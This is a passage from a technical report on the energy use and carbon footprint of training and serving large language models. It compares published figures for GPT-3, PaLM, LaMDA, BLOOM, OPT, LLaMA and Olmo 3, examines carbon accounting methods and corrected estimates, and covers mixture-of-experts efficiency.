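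The true value may lie above that range, because chips that do more arithmetic each second usually draw more power. Google reports that LaMDA's chips averaged about 69 trillion operations a second. The chips for Google's Switch Transformer, the model with the lowest power, ran at 34 trillion, and those for the other models ran at 42 to 48 trillion. Even so, the borrowed figure is unlikely to be wrong by close to the factor of five that an assumed peak speed introduced for GPT-3.

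A larger discrepancy concerns LaMDA's training compute. Google multiplied the chips' peak speed, the time and a utilisation of 56.5%, and got 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. Google researchers have also published 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, together with a count of 674 billion training tokens. The larger figure is what the usual rule gives:

6 × 137 billion parameters × 674 billion tokens = 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP

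The two figures cannot both describe a run of 1.42 million chip-hours. To perform 5.54 × 10²³ operations in that time, the chips would have had to sustain 88% of their peak speed for two months, nearly twice the 46% that PaLM reached. The smaller figure corresponds to about 430 billion tokens. The token count may belong to a longer run, or the chip-hours may leave out part of the training. Google has not reconciled the two figures.

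Google calculated LaMDA's 451 MWh from time and power, so if the chip-hours are right, the total is the same whichever compute figure is correct. LaMDA used 4.6 picojoules per operation with the smaller compute figure and 2.9 with the larger. PaLM, trained on a newer and more efficient chip, used 5.0 with lost time included and 3.3 without. On either basis, the larger figure would make LaMDA's older chip look more efficient than its successor, which is another reason to doubt that the figure describes LaMDA's training run.

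### OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA under one set of assumptions

Meta tried to remove some of these differences in 2023, when it released LLaMA. It recalculated the energy and emissions of the LLaMA models and of two earlier models close to GPT-3 in size, OPT (Meta's own 175-billion-parameter model) and BLOOM (from the open research collaboration BigScience). All of them were trained on Nvidia's A100 chip. Meta assumed the same power per chip (400 watts), PUE (1.1) and carbon intensity (the US average of 0.385 kg per kWh) for every model.

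| | Chip-hours | Training energy | Emissions on the grid actually used | Emissions at 0.385 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 809,472 | 356 MWh | 82 tonnes | 137 tonnes |
| BLOOM | 1,082,880 | 475 MWh | 27 tonnes | 183 tonnes |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 1,022,362 | 449 MWh | | 173 tonnes |

Training BLOOM emitted a third as much greenhouse gas as training OPT, even though it used more energy, because its electricity had a carbon intensity of 0.057 kg CO2eq per kWh, against 0.231 for OPT. On the same grid, BLOOM would have emitted a third more than OPT. Actual emissions therefore measure how much greenhouse gas each model caused, but they have to be adjusted to a common grid to tell which team used less energy.

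The smaller LLaMA models used much less energy: 233 MWh for 33 billion parameters, 59 MWh for 13 billion and 36 MWh for 7 billion. The largest LLaMA model used 26% more energy than OPT, with little more than a third of the parameters, because Meta trained it on far more text per parameter.

Meta's common assumptions make the comparison fairer, but they do not make the totals accurate. The 400 watts is the A100's rated power, and because Meta used the same power and PUE for every model, the energy column is just the chip-hours multiplied by 0.44 kilowatts. If one team kept its chips busier than another and so drew more power, the table would not reflect the difference. The hours also come from different sources. For OPT, Meta estimated 34 days on 992 chips after consulting the training logs.

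The use of rated power also complicates any comparison with GPT-3. By these figures, OPT used 28% of GPT-3's energy for a model of the same size, but GPT-3's 330 watts include the rest of the server, while OPT's 400 watts cover only the chip. The V100's measured power exceeded its rating by a tenth. Adding the same proportion to OPT's total for the rest of the server would bring it to about 390 MWh, or 30% of GPT-3's, which is still far less. The gap between OPT and LLaMA is 26%, so that comparison would be less reliable if the two figures did not rest on the same assumptions.

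### Gross, net, location-based and market-based carbon

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies follow, has two methods for calculating emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based method multiplies consumption by the average carbon intensity of the grid that supplies the site. The market-based method uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, regardless of the source of the power the site receives. Patterson and colleagues' "gross" emissions correspond to the location-based method. Their "net" emissions follow a stricter version of the market-based method, in which Google accounts for its purchases hourly and locally.

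Under these contracts, Google agrees to pay a wind farm a fixed long-term price for its power and a certificate for each megawatt-hour. Google sells the power into the wholesale market, where it mixes with electricity from coal, gas and other sources. It buys ordinary power for the data centre from the local utility and sets the certificates against that consumption.

For 1,000 MWh used at Google's Iowa data centre, the carbon intensities already given for December 2020 lead to three different totals:

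| Method | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Location-based, or gross | 478 tonnes |
| Net, counting only clean power from the same grid in the same hour | 80 tonnes |
| Market-based, with certificates matched over a year | 0 tonnes |

Google's hourly rule does not count surplus clean power from one hour toward another, so clean power bought at night cannot offset coal power used in the afternoon. The gap between gross and net carbon intensity varies by site and over time. Patterson and colleagues report the same gross and net intensity, 0.545 kg per kWh, for the data centre in Taiwan where Google trained its T5 model in 2019. In Georgia the two were also equal when Google trained Meena, but by the time of Switch Transformer ten months later, gross intensity was 0.403 and net intensity was 0.330. Converting between gross and net figures therefore requires knowing the place and the date.

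Buying clean power reduces emissions only if it leads to generation that would not otherwise have existed, a condition known as additionality. Patterson and colleagues argue that Google's long-term contracts meet this condition because a guaranteed income makes new wind and solar farms easier to finance. The case for additionality is much weaker when a company buys spare certificates from a wind farm that has been running for years. Anthony and colleagues leave certificates and offsets out of their software because they want to encourage researchers to use less energy.

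Annual grid averages can also misstate the emissions of a particular run. Anthony and colleagues found that in Denmark, training a model in the cleanest hours could emit a quarter as much as training it in the dirtiest. Timing matters less for a run that lasts two months, day and night, than for a job of a few hours.

Google's comparison of LaMDA with GPT-3 mixes methods of carbon accounting. Google reported that training LaMDA had a carbon footprint 21 times smaller than GPT-3's. LaMDA used 2.9 times less energy, and the remaining factor of 7.7 comes from the carbon intensities assumed for the electricity, which were 0.056 kg of CO2e per kWh for Google and the American average of 0.429 for Microsoft. The 0.056 is so low that it probably subtracts Google's clean-energy purchases, whereas the 0.429 ignores any that Microsoft made. The energy comparison is sound to within perhaps a fifth, but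 the carbon comparison is of little use for judging either model.

### The search that came out 88 times too high

The best-known error in this field concerns neural architecture search, an automated process in which software generates many candidate model designs, trains each one briefly and keeps the most promising. In 2019, Google researchers used it to find the Evolved Transformer, a modified version of the design behind most language models. The same year, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that such a search, run on ordinary hardware in an average American data centre, would emit 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, more than half of what Patterson and colleagues later calculated for GPT-3.

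Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, reviewed the calculation in 2021. Strubell and her co-authors had assumed that each of the search's 979 million training steps trained a full-size model on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. To save time and money, the researchers who ran the search had instead tested each design on a smaller model with an eighth of the data per step, so each test fit on one chip.

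Assumed: 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours × 8 chips = 2.19 million chip-hours

Actual method: 979 million steps × 0.00012 hours × 1 chip = 0.12 million chip-hours

The correction divided the estimate by 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues then replaced the average data centre and the P100 chips with what Google had used, which was 32,633 hours on its TPU v2 at a measured 208 watts and a PUE of 1.10. The search consumed 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate.

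Only part of the factor of 88 comes from a mistake. Strubell and her co-authors misread how the search worked, which made their figure 18.7 times too high for the case they set out to describe. The remaining factor of nearly five comes from Google's own chips and buildings, which they had never claimed to describe. The 18.7 may itself be a little too high, because it keeps the original assumption of 189 watts per P100, while Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts for that chip with its server. At 271 watts, the corrected search would emit about 22 tonnes in an average data centre, and the original figure would be 13 times too high.

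The error also changed the practical conclusion. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer cut emissions by 48.5 tonnes when Google trained Meena. That saving is about fifteen times the 3.2 tonnes emitted by the search that produced the design, but only about a sixth of the mistaken estimate of 284 tonnes. They add that newspapers had presented the search's emissions as those of training a single model, although researchers can reuse the resulting design without searching again.

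Patterson and colleagues saw the episode as a reason to distrust outsiders' retrospective estimates. They conceded that the details had been scattered across several parts of the original paper, and recommended that developers measure and publish their own energy use. Strubell and her co-authors had already asked in 2019 for papers to report training time and computing resources, so that others could compare models directly. Strubell also advised Patterson and colleagues on their 2021 paper, and they credit her with suggesting that they add the five large models, including GPT-3.

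Neither side treated the mistake as a reason to keep such figures private. They differ more in what they want counted. In the 2026 paper, Fernandez, Strubell and their co-authors object to reporting only one stage of a model's life, but they do not return to the factor of 88. Anyone can check the correction's factor of 18.7 from the published description of the search, but the rest of the correction depends on power readings and chip-hours that only Google held.

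### Attempts to reconstruct and standardise figures in 2026

Outside researchers still try to estimate training energy. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) fitted a formula to 410 configurations of BERT, a small language model, on a single machine with eight consumer graphics cards. The formula predicts energy from the amount of computation, the movement of data in memory, and the speed lost when several chips share the work. It does reasonably well on BERT, explaining about 85% of the variation in energy use.

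Zoubeirou a Mayaki then applied the formula to five large models. The result depends heavily on how the engineers divide the work among the chips. With sharded data parallelism, each chip handles different text and stores only part of the model. With tensor parallelism, the chips split the arithmetic inside each layer and must constantly exchange results.

| | Reported | Estimate, sharded data parallelism | Estimate, tensor parallelism |
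|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 MWh | 17 MWh | 696 MWh |
| Meena | 232 MWh | 7 MWh | 277 MWh |
| Switch Transformer | 179 MWh | 8 MWh | 337 MWh |
| T5 | 86 MWh | 3 MWh | 106 MWh |
| GShard | 24 MWh | 2 MWh | 69 MWh |

The tensor-parallel estimates fall within a factor of three of the reported values and put the models in nearly the right order. The others are too low by factors of 14 to 74. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the exercise as an order-of-magnitude check, but these lower estimates are off by more than an order of magnitude.

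Much of the trouble comes from the difference in scale between the experiments and the large models. The BERT runs used about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour at most, and GPT-3 used more than ten million times that. In the fitted formula, doubling the computation adds only about 15% to the energy. That suits short jobs with a large fixed energy overhead, but doubling the length of a run like GPT-3's would roughly double its energy. The older method of multiplying chip-hours by power is more reliable when the chip-hours are known.

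Fernandez and colleagues propose common rules for reporting, rather than better estimates, using life cycle assessment under two existing international standards, ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. An assessor states the functional unit and the system boundary, lists the resources used at each stage, converts them into environmental effects, and checks how sensitive the result is to missing data. They note that, without agreed boundaries, estimates of the water that language models use have differed by orders of magnitude, partly because some include the water consumed at power stations and others do not. They also criticise the common practice of reporting only the graphics chips' power, or a rated maximum instead of a measurement.

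They consider the objection that companies will not release the necessary data. They answer that assessors can begin with representative averages and secondary sources, and that disclosure is improving, with Nvidia now publishing figures for the manufacture of its chips. Averages are better than nothing, but in the architecture search, moving from typical hardware to Google's own changed the result nearly fivefold, even after the misunderstanding about the method had been cleared up. Under a standard, assessors would at least have to state which inputs were averages.

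### What developers have to disclose

Much of what the public knows about training energy comes from voluntary disclosure. In February 2021, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, privately gave Patterson and colleagues the speed, power and PUE figures behind GPT-3's 1,287 MWh. Smith and Geach wanted to include GPT-4, which OpenAI released two years later, in their comparison, but its technical report gave no details of the training.

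The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some disclosure compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, must keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption. If they don't know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. The duty took effect for new models in August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Fernandez and colleagues cite the 2027 date and refer to the transparency chapter of the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

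The developer gives this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but does not have to publish the energy figure. Regulators may therefore have comparable figures for many models while outside researchers still have to estimate them. Even the regulators' figures may not be comparable, because an estimate based on computing resources can use rated power and an assumed speed, as the 189 MWh estimate for GPT-3 did. The Act does allow the European Commission to set measurement and calculation methods to make the documentation comparable and verifiable.

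Proposals in the United States have been weaker. Fernandez and colleagues cite the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a 2024 Senate bill that would have set up a voluntary reporting system but did not become law. They ask developers to add energy and deployment data to the model cards they already publish, and to the tests that government institutes in the US and Britain run before release. They also want public standards bodies to write the reporting rules, because companies have commercial reasons to withhold such data.

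## Energy used outside the final training run

The 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 and the 3,500 MWh for PaLM each cover a single training run. They exclude the experiments before that run, the tuning and use after it, and the manufacture of the chips. OpenAI and Google have published little about this other energy use for GPT-3 and PaLM. The best evidence comes from two open projects: BLOOM, which BigScience finished in 2022, and Olmo 3, a family of smaller models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in 2025.

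### Idle power and manufacturing

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimate in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* that BLOOM's final training run emitted 24.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent if only the electricity for the chips is counted, and 50.5 tonnes if idle power and manufacturing are included.

The first step is the usual calculation without PUE, using the A100's rated power and the carbon intensity of the French grid.

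1.083 million chip-hours × 400 watts = 433 MWh

433 MWh × 0.057 kg per kWh = 24.7 tonnes

For the second step, Luccioni and colleagues measured the computer cluster's power use in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts (kW). Turning the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. Almost half of that, 91 kW, kept the cluster ready to compute. The run used 384 chips for about 2,820 hours, so keeping the cluster ready took 257 MWh and emitted 14.6 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

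Multiplying the chips' energy use by the data centre's PUE would have missed most of that energy. The PUE of 1.2 adds only 87 MWh to the chips' 433 MWh, because PUE counts all the power that reaches the computing equipment as useful, including what idle servers draw.

The third step adds embodied emissions, those from making the equipment. The manufacturer of a similar server estimates that making one emits about 2,500 kg of CO2 equivalent, excluding the graphics chips. Nvidia did not disclose a figure for its chips, so Luccioni and colleagues used an outside estimate of 150 kg each, which they describe as a lower bound. The computing centre replaces its machines after six years and uses them 85% of the time, so each machine's emissions are spread over about 44,700 working hours.

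Servers: 2,500 kg ÷ 44,700 hours × 135,000 server-hours = 7.6 tonnes

Chips: 150 kg ÷ 44,700 hours × 1.083 million chip-hours = 3.6 tonnes

| | Energy | Emissions | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at rated power | 433 MWh | 24.7 tonnes | 49% |
| Idle power and infrastructure | 257 MWh | 14.6 tonnes | 29% |
| Manufacturing | | 11.2 tonnes | 22% |
| Total | 690 MWh | 50.5 tonnes | |

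The first two rows overlap because a chip's rated power includes what it draws when idle, and the second row counts that idle power again. At 400 watts each, 384 chips would draw 154 kW, but their measured draw was only 109 kW above the idle load. The measured total of 200 kW over 2,820 hours comes to 564 MWh instead of 690, which lowers the overall footprint from 50.5 tonnes to about 43. The lower energy figure is still 19% above the 475 MWh that Meta assigned to BLOOM in its normalised comparison.

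Manufacturing makes up a large share of BLOOM's footprint mainly because French electricity is so clean. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) used a similar figure for manufacturing emissions per chip-hour for Olmo 3, but manufacturing came to only 4% of the total because their data centre in Texas runs on electricity with almost six times the carbon intensity. Since hardware accounts for a larger share of emissions when power is cleaner, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) argue in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* for counting its impact over its whole life. Otherwise, a developer who replaces working chips with more efficient ones appears to have cut emissions, when some of those emissions have only moved from the power station to the factory.

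### Experiments and smaller sister models

BigScience ran many other jobs on the same computer, and Luccioni and colleagues added up the chip energy of all of them:

| Part of the project | Energy |
|---|---|
| Final BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) | 433 MWh |
| 104-billion-parameter model | 267 MWh |
| 1-billion-parameter model | 159 MWh |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 87 MWh |
| 6-billion-parameter model | 52 MWh |
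| Other models | 64 MWh |
| Data processing, benchmarking and similar work | 58 MWh |
| Evaluation | 43 MWh |
| Total | 1,163 MWh |

The whole BLOOM project used 2.7 times as much energy as its final training run, the figure people usually quote. Including idle power and manufacturing, the project emitted about 124 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, five times the 24.7 tonnes from powering the chips in the final run. For OPT, Meta's team estimated that the whole project came to roughly twice the final run. Meta reported using 2,638 MWh to develop the LLaMA family, 3.4 times the combined energy of its four final runs.

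How much of this energy to attribute to BLOOM is partly a matter of choice. The experiments helped BigScience settle on the final design, but the team also released several of the smaller models, which other people use, so it would be reasonable to attribute some of the energy to those models instead. However the energy is divided, a figure for the final run alone leaves it out.

### Olmo 3: 12,300 MWh for a family of small models

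*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* has better data, because two of its three authors work at the institute that built Olmo 3. The family has two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both dense models. Morrison and colleagues measured the power of each Nvidia H100 chip at intervals of less than a second, then multiplied the result by 1.74 for the rest of the server and network equipment and by a PUE of 1.2:

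training energy = chip energy × 1.74 × 1.2 = chip energy × 2.09

On this basis, the 32-billion-parameter base model used 1,515 MWh, 18% more than GPT-3, although it has less than a fifth of the parameters. The institute trained it on about 6 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as GPT-3, so the run took three to four times as much computation.

The comparison with GPT-3, however, depends on the multiplier applied to the roughly 725 MWh that the chips used. The factor of 1.74 is a general estimate by the research group Epoch AI, not a measurement of this cluster. If the combined multiplier were 1.77 instead of 2.09, the two models would have used the same amount of electricity. It is safe to say that the 32-billion-parameter model took about as much electricity as GPT-3.

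All the final runs for both sizes came to 1,947 MWh, less than a sixth of what the project used. Dividing the reported emissions by the carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh gives the energy for the other parts:

| | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1,947 MWh | 647 tonnes |
| Development | about 8,300 MWh | 2,757 tonnes |
| Generating training data | about 2,030 MWh | 675 tonnes |
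| Manufacturing | | 172 tonnes |
| Total | about 12,300 MWh | 4,251 tonnes |

Development here means failed runs, searches for good settings, and ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient to see whether it matters). The row for training data covers a use of energy that GPT-3 and BLOOM hardly had. The institute used existing models to write training data for Olmo 3, which took slightly more energy than all the final runs combined. This energy estimate is rougher than the others. The work ran on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips, and the published emissions match an assumed 200 watts per processor with the overhead and carbon intensity of the Texas site.

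Leaving out the data generation, development took 82% of the chip-hours. The share varies a great deal between stages:

| Stage | Chip-hours in total | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 93% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.07 million | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 92% |

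The GPT-3 and PaLM figures cover only pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Mid-training follows, using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. The final mid-training runs took only 62,000 chip-hours, but the team used 2.4 million to find out which mixture of texts worked best. That is nearly twice as many as the final pretraining runs took for both model sizes.

Some of the same researchers had studied an earlier series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) reported that the impact of development was about 50% of that of training, which would make it a third of the two combined. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* instead gives the earlier result as about 50% of total compute. Development has therefore grown from either half or one times the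 final runs to 4.6 times, a steep increase on either reading. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages. Olmo 3 had at least six main cycles of experiments, compared with one for a project that only pretrains.

### Post-training and the cost of reasoning

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The institute used these methods to make two versions of each Olmo 3 model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning.

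For the larger model, post-training took 98.5 MWh for Think, about 17 times the 5.7 MWh for Instruct. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate attempts before it can be trained on them. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in Think's post-training. One group of chips generated the attempts while another updated the parameters. The second group spent about three-quarters of its time waiting for the first, and while waiting its chips drew 130–220 watts each, compared with about 600 for the chips generating attempts.

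The factor of 17 does not hold for reasoning models in general, or even for both sizes of Olmo 3. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Think took 8.5 MWh and Instruct took 4.6, a ratio of less than two. Even the 98.5 MWh is 6.5% of what the larger base model used. Post-training experiments used far more energy. Reinforcement learning took 1.4 million chip-hours across the project, more than the final pretraining runs, and over 90% of those hours went into runs that did not produce a released model.

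### Experiments at the largest companies

The final training run's share of computing at major AI companies appears to be similar to Olmo 3's 18%, even though Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards and a research institute might experiment more than a company would. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* cites an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final runs take 10–23% of research and development spending on computing at three major AI companies. By this estimate, the companies spend four to ten times as much on all their research computing as on the final runs.

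Those shares measure spending, which tracks energy only loosely. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does, so they perform fewer operations per dollar. Final runs would therefore account for a larger share of floating-point operations than of spending, which would make the gap smaller, not larger as Morrison and colleagues write. The effect on energy is probably slight. For Olmo 3, where they could measure both, development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the chip energy. A company's research budget also includes work on ideas for later models, or ideas that no model uses, which nobody can assign neatly to one release.

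### How many queries equal a training run

A model is trained once but uses electricity every time it answers a query. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on 16 chips in Google's cloud for about 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per request. Three-quarters of the energy went to keeping the model loaded and ready for requests. At 4 Wh each, BLOOM would have to answer about 109 million requests to match the 433 MWh that its training chips used. At the 558 requests an hour it received, that would take 22 years.

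Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024), in *Power Hungry Processing*, made the same comparison for BLOOMz, a set of smaller BLOOM models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They divided the energy of training and fine-tuning by the energy per query:

| Parameters | Training and fine-tuning | Energy per query | Queries to equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 11.0 MWh | 0.054 Wh | 205 million |
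| 1.7 billion | 18.1 MWh | 0.062 Wh | 292 million |
| 3 billion | 28.9 MWh | 0.073 Wh | 396 million |
| 7 billion | 59.3 MWh | 0.10 Wh | 593 million |

The largest of these models took over five times as much energy to train as the smallest, but uses only about twice as much per query, so it has to answer more queries before they use as much energy as its training did. With ten million users each asking one question a day, that would take about two months.

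These queries required much less computation than a conversation with a chatbot. The models answered in one or two tokens when classifying a text and in about ten when summarising one, and longer answers take more energy. However, the experiment processed queries one at a time, which uses more energy per query than processing many together, as a busy service does. Across the ten tasks in *Power Hungry Processing*, the average energy per query ranged from 0.002 Wh for classifying a text to 2.9 Wh for generating an image.

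Google and OpenAI have since published figures from their own services. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overhead 0.02 Wh each. Counting only the accelerators in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, networks outside Google's data centres, the user's device, and requests for images or video.

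Chun, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Water and Energy Use*, report a median of 0.33 Wh per query to ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. They traced a sample of 0.1% of queries to the servers that handled them and used data-centre records from three cloud providers, which cover more than a quarter of the capacity OpenAI uses to answer queries. The figure includes servers, networking, cooling and idle equipment, but not training. Unlike Google's figure, it covers images and audio as well as text, so we can't tell from the two figures which company's models are more efficient.

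Both are medians, which describe a typical query but are a poor basis for estimating the total. A few long or awkward requests use far more energy than the rest and raise the average without moving the median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for that reason. Their method also averages out differences between prompts, because they calculate an average for each model, rank the models by it, and take the average of the model that serves the middle prompt. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably understate the energy Google uses to answer them.

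The medians allow a rough comparison with training. Training PaLM used 3,500 MWh, as much as about 15 billion prompts at 0.24 Wh, and training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh, as much as about 4 billion queries at 0.33 Wh. The true numbers would be lower if the average query uses more than the median one. A service that answers a billion queries a day would reach either number in about two weeks or less. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, when about 440 million prompts would have matched PaLM's training.

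Another way to combine the two costs is to spread the training energy over all the queries a model answers in its lifetime, an approach that Chun and colleagues discuss for pretraining:

training energy per query = training energy ÷ lifetime queries

If a model that took as much energy to train as GPT-3 answered 10 billion queries, training would add 0.13 Wh to each. Over 100 billion queries, it would add 0.013 Wh. Arguments that reuse justifies large models rely on this division, and the result depends on whether the total includes energy used in development. If development raises the total to about five times the energy of the final run, as it did for Olmo 3, the 0.13 Wh becomes 0.65 Wh, twice the energy of answering the median query. The result also depends on how long people use the model, because a developer that replaces its models every few months has fewer queries over which to spread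 the energy used to make each one.

Companies report different splits between training and use. *Power Hungry Processing* cites three company figures: use makes up an estimated 80–90% of demand for machine-learning computing in Amazon's cloud, 60% of Google's machine-learning energy, and about a third of Meta's machine-learning carbon footprint. These figures measure different things, cover all kinds of machine learning, and predate ChatGPT's growth.

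### What this means for PaLM

Google's chip-hour count for PaLM covers only the final training run, including downtime and repeated steps. Google also trained versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters on the same text. Together they have 13% as many parameters as the full model, so they would have taken roughly another 450 MWh at the same energy per operation. Google has not published the energy used in the experiments that led to PaLM's design.

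If PaLM's whole development used between 2 and 2.7 times as much energy as the final run, as for OPT and BLOOM, two projects from the same period, the total would be roughly 7,000 to 9,400 MWh. Olmo 3's ratio for pretraining alone, 3.2, would give about 11,000 MWh. Its ratio for the whole project is higher, mostly because of experiments with mid-training and data mixing and partly because of post-training, but PaLM's figure covers only pretraining, so the two are not comparable. Even 7,000 MWh could be too high, because experiments on small models do not use more energy when the final model is huge, and a very large final run may well account for a larger share of the total.

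Manufacturing the chips also adds to PaLM's emissions. At BLOOM's rate of about 10 grams per chip-hour, manufacturing would add about 87 tonnes for 8.4 million chip-hours, almost a third of the 271 tonnes reported for electricity. Google's TPUs and servers differ from the machines behind that rate, so this estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Energy used outside the final run also makes the comparison with GPT-3 less certain. PaLM's final run used 2.7 times as much energy as GPT-3's, but that ratio applies to the whole projects only if both companies spent the same share of their energy on experiments. If OpenAI's whole project used three times the energy of its final run and Google's used twice, the ratio falls to 1.8. If those multiples are reversed, it rises to about 4.

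## How much energy a better architecture saves

A model's architecture is what its layers are and how numbers pass through them. One architecture is more efficient than another if it reaches the same quality with less energy, on the same chips and in the same data centre. Few published comparisons keep quality, chips and data centre the same, so a reported saving usually combines the effects of a better design and newer chips, and sometimes of a cleaner grid.

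Patterson and colleagues sort the possible savings into four factors, which they call the "4Ms":

| Factor | What changes | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A more efficient architecture | 5–10 times less computation |
| Machine | Chips built for machine learning instead of general-purpose ones | 2–5 times more work per watt |
| Mechanization | A cloud data centre instead of a company's own | 1.4–2 times less energy |
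| Map | A site with cleaner electricity | 5–10 times less carbon |

The upper ends of the ranges multiply to the headline figures, a hundredfold saving in energy and a thousandfold saving in emissions. The lower ends multiply to 14 and 70. The fourth factor saves no energy, so it counts only toward the emissions figures. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, a blog post on the same work, starts the range for the model at 3 instead of 5.

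Google's worked example starts with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, running on an older Nvidia chip (the P100) in an average data centre. By 2021, Google could reach the same quality with 83 times less energy. A new architecture called Primer cut energy use by a factor of about 4, compared with about 14 for the TPU v4 chip and 1.4 for a more efficient data centre.

The automated search that produced Primer used 6.2 MWh, slightly less than the 7.5 MWh used two years earlier in the search that produced the Evolved Transformer. In a rare controlled comparison, Patterson and colleagues trained the Evolved Transformer and the original Transformer to the same accuracy on the same chips. The original needed 1.6 times as much computation, but only 1.2 times as much energy on the P100 and 1.3 times as much on Google's TPU v2. The energy saving was smaller because both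 chips performed fewer operations per second on the Evolved Transformer.

Counting operations leaves out the energy used to move data. Patterson and colleagues put one access to a chip's main memory at 1,300 picojoules, about 6,000 times the 0.21 picojoules for one 16-bit operation. They also mention an automated search that found models that ran faster despite using 2.4 times as many operations. A design that halves the arithmetic can therefore save much less than half the electricity, especially if it fetches more data.

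### How a mixture of experts works

The largest claimed savings come from the mixture of experts, the usual kind of sparse model. In a dense model such as GPT-3, each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, engineers replace the feed-forward part of some layers with many parallel versions, called experts. Google's GLaM has 64 experts in every second layer. When a token reaches one of these layers, as a list of numbers, the following happens:

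1. A small gating network multiplies the list by its own parameters and produces one score per expert.
2. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. The software sends the token to the two experts with the highest weights, which may sit on different chips.
4. Those two experts process the token, while the other 62 do nothing for it.
5. The layer averages the two results according to their weights and passes the average on.

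Training adjusts the gating network together with the experts, so nobody decides by hand which expert handles what.

An expert that does nothing for a token adds no arithmetic, so the rule for training compute counts only the active parameters, those that a single token uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Adding experts raises a model's total number of parameters but barely changes the number that are active. In one *GLaM* experiment, going from 32 to 256 experts raised a small model's total parameters from 20 billion to 105 billion, but its active parameters rose only from 1.878 billion to 1.886 billion. Scores generally improved as the number of experts grew.

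A sparse model's extra parameters still take up memory. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates that the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 fill about 1,250 gigabytes, although each token uses only 37 billion of them. A sparse model therefore needs more chips than a dense model with the same compute per token. *GLaM* notes that this makes a sparse model expensive to serve when few people are using it.

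Uneven routing also wastes energy. Without a correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The chips holding those experts become a bottleneck, while the others sit idle and still draw power. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's early remedy, which limited how many tokens each expert could take from a batch, let the overflow skip the layer, and added a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse, so the company DeepSeek (2024) relies mainly on a different method. After each training step, its software slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

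### GShard, Switch Transformer and the factor of 55

GShard, a translation model, has about 600 billion parameters, and Switch Transformer, a general text model, has 1.5 trillion. Both use only about 1.5 billion parameters per token. Patterson and colleagues measured 24 MWh for training GShard and 179 MWh for Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer used more energy mostly because it trained for longer. Google ran 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 3 days to train GShard and for 27 days to train Switch Transformer.

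They also write that GShard used about 55 times less energy than GPT-3. Their own figures give 53, and energy per operation shows where the factor comes from:

| | Training energy | Saving relative to GPT-3 | From less computation | From less energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 24 MWh | 53 times | 24 times | 2.3 times |
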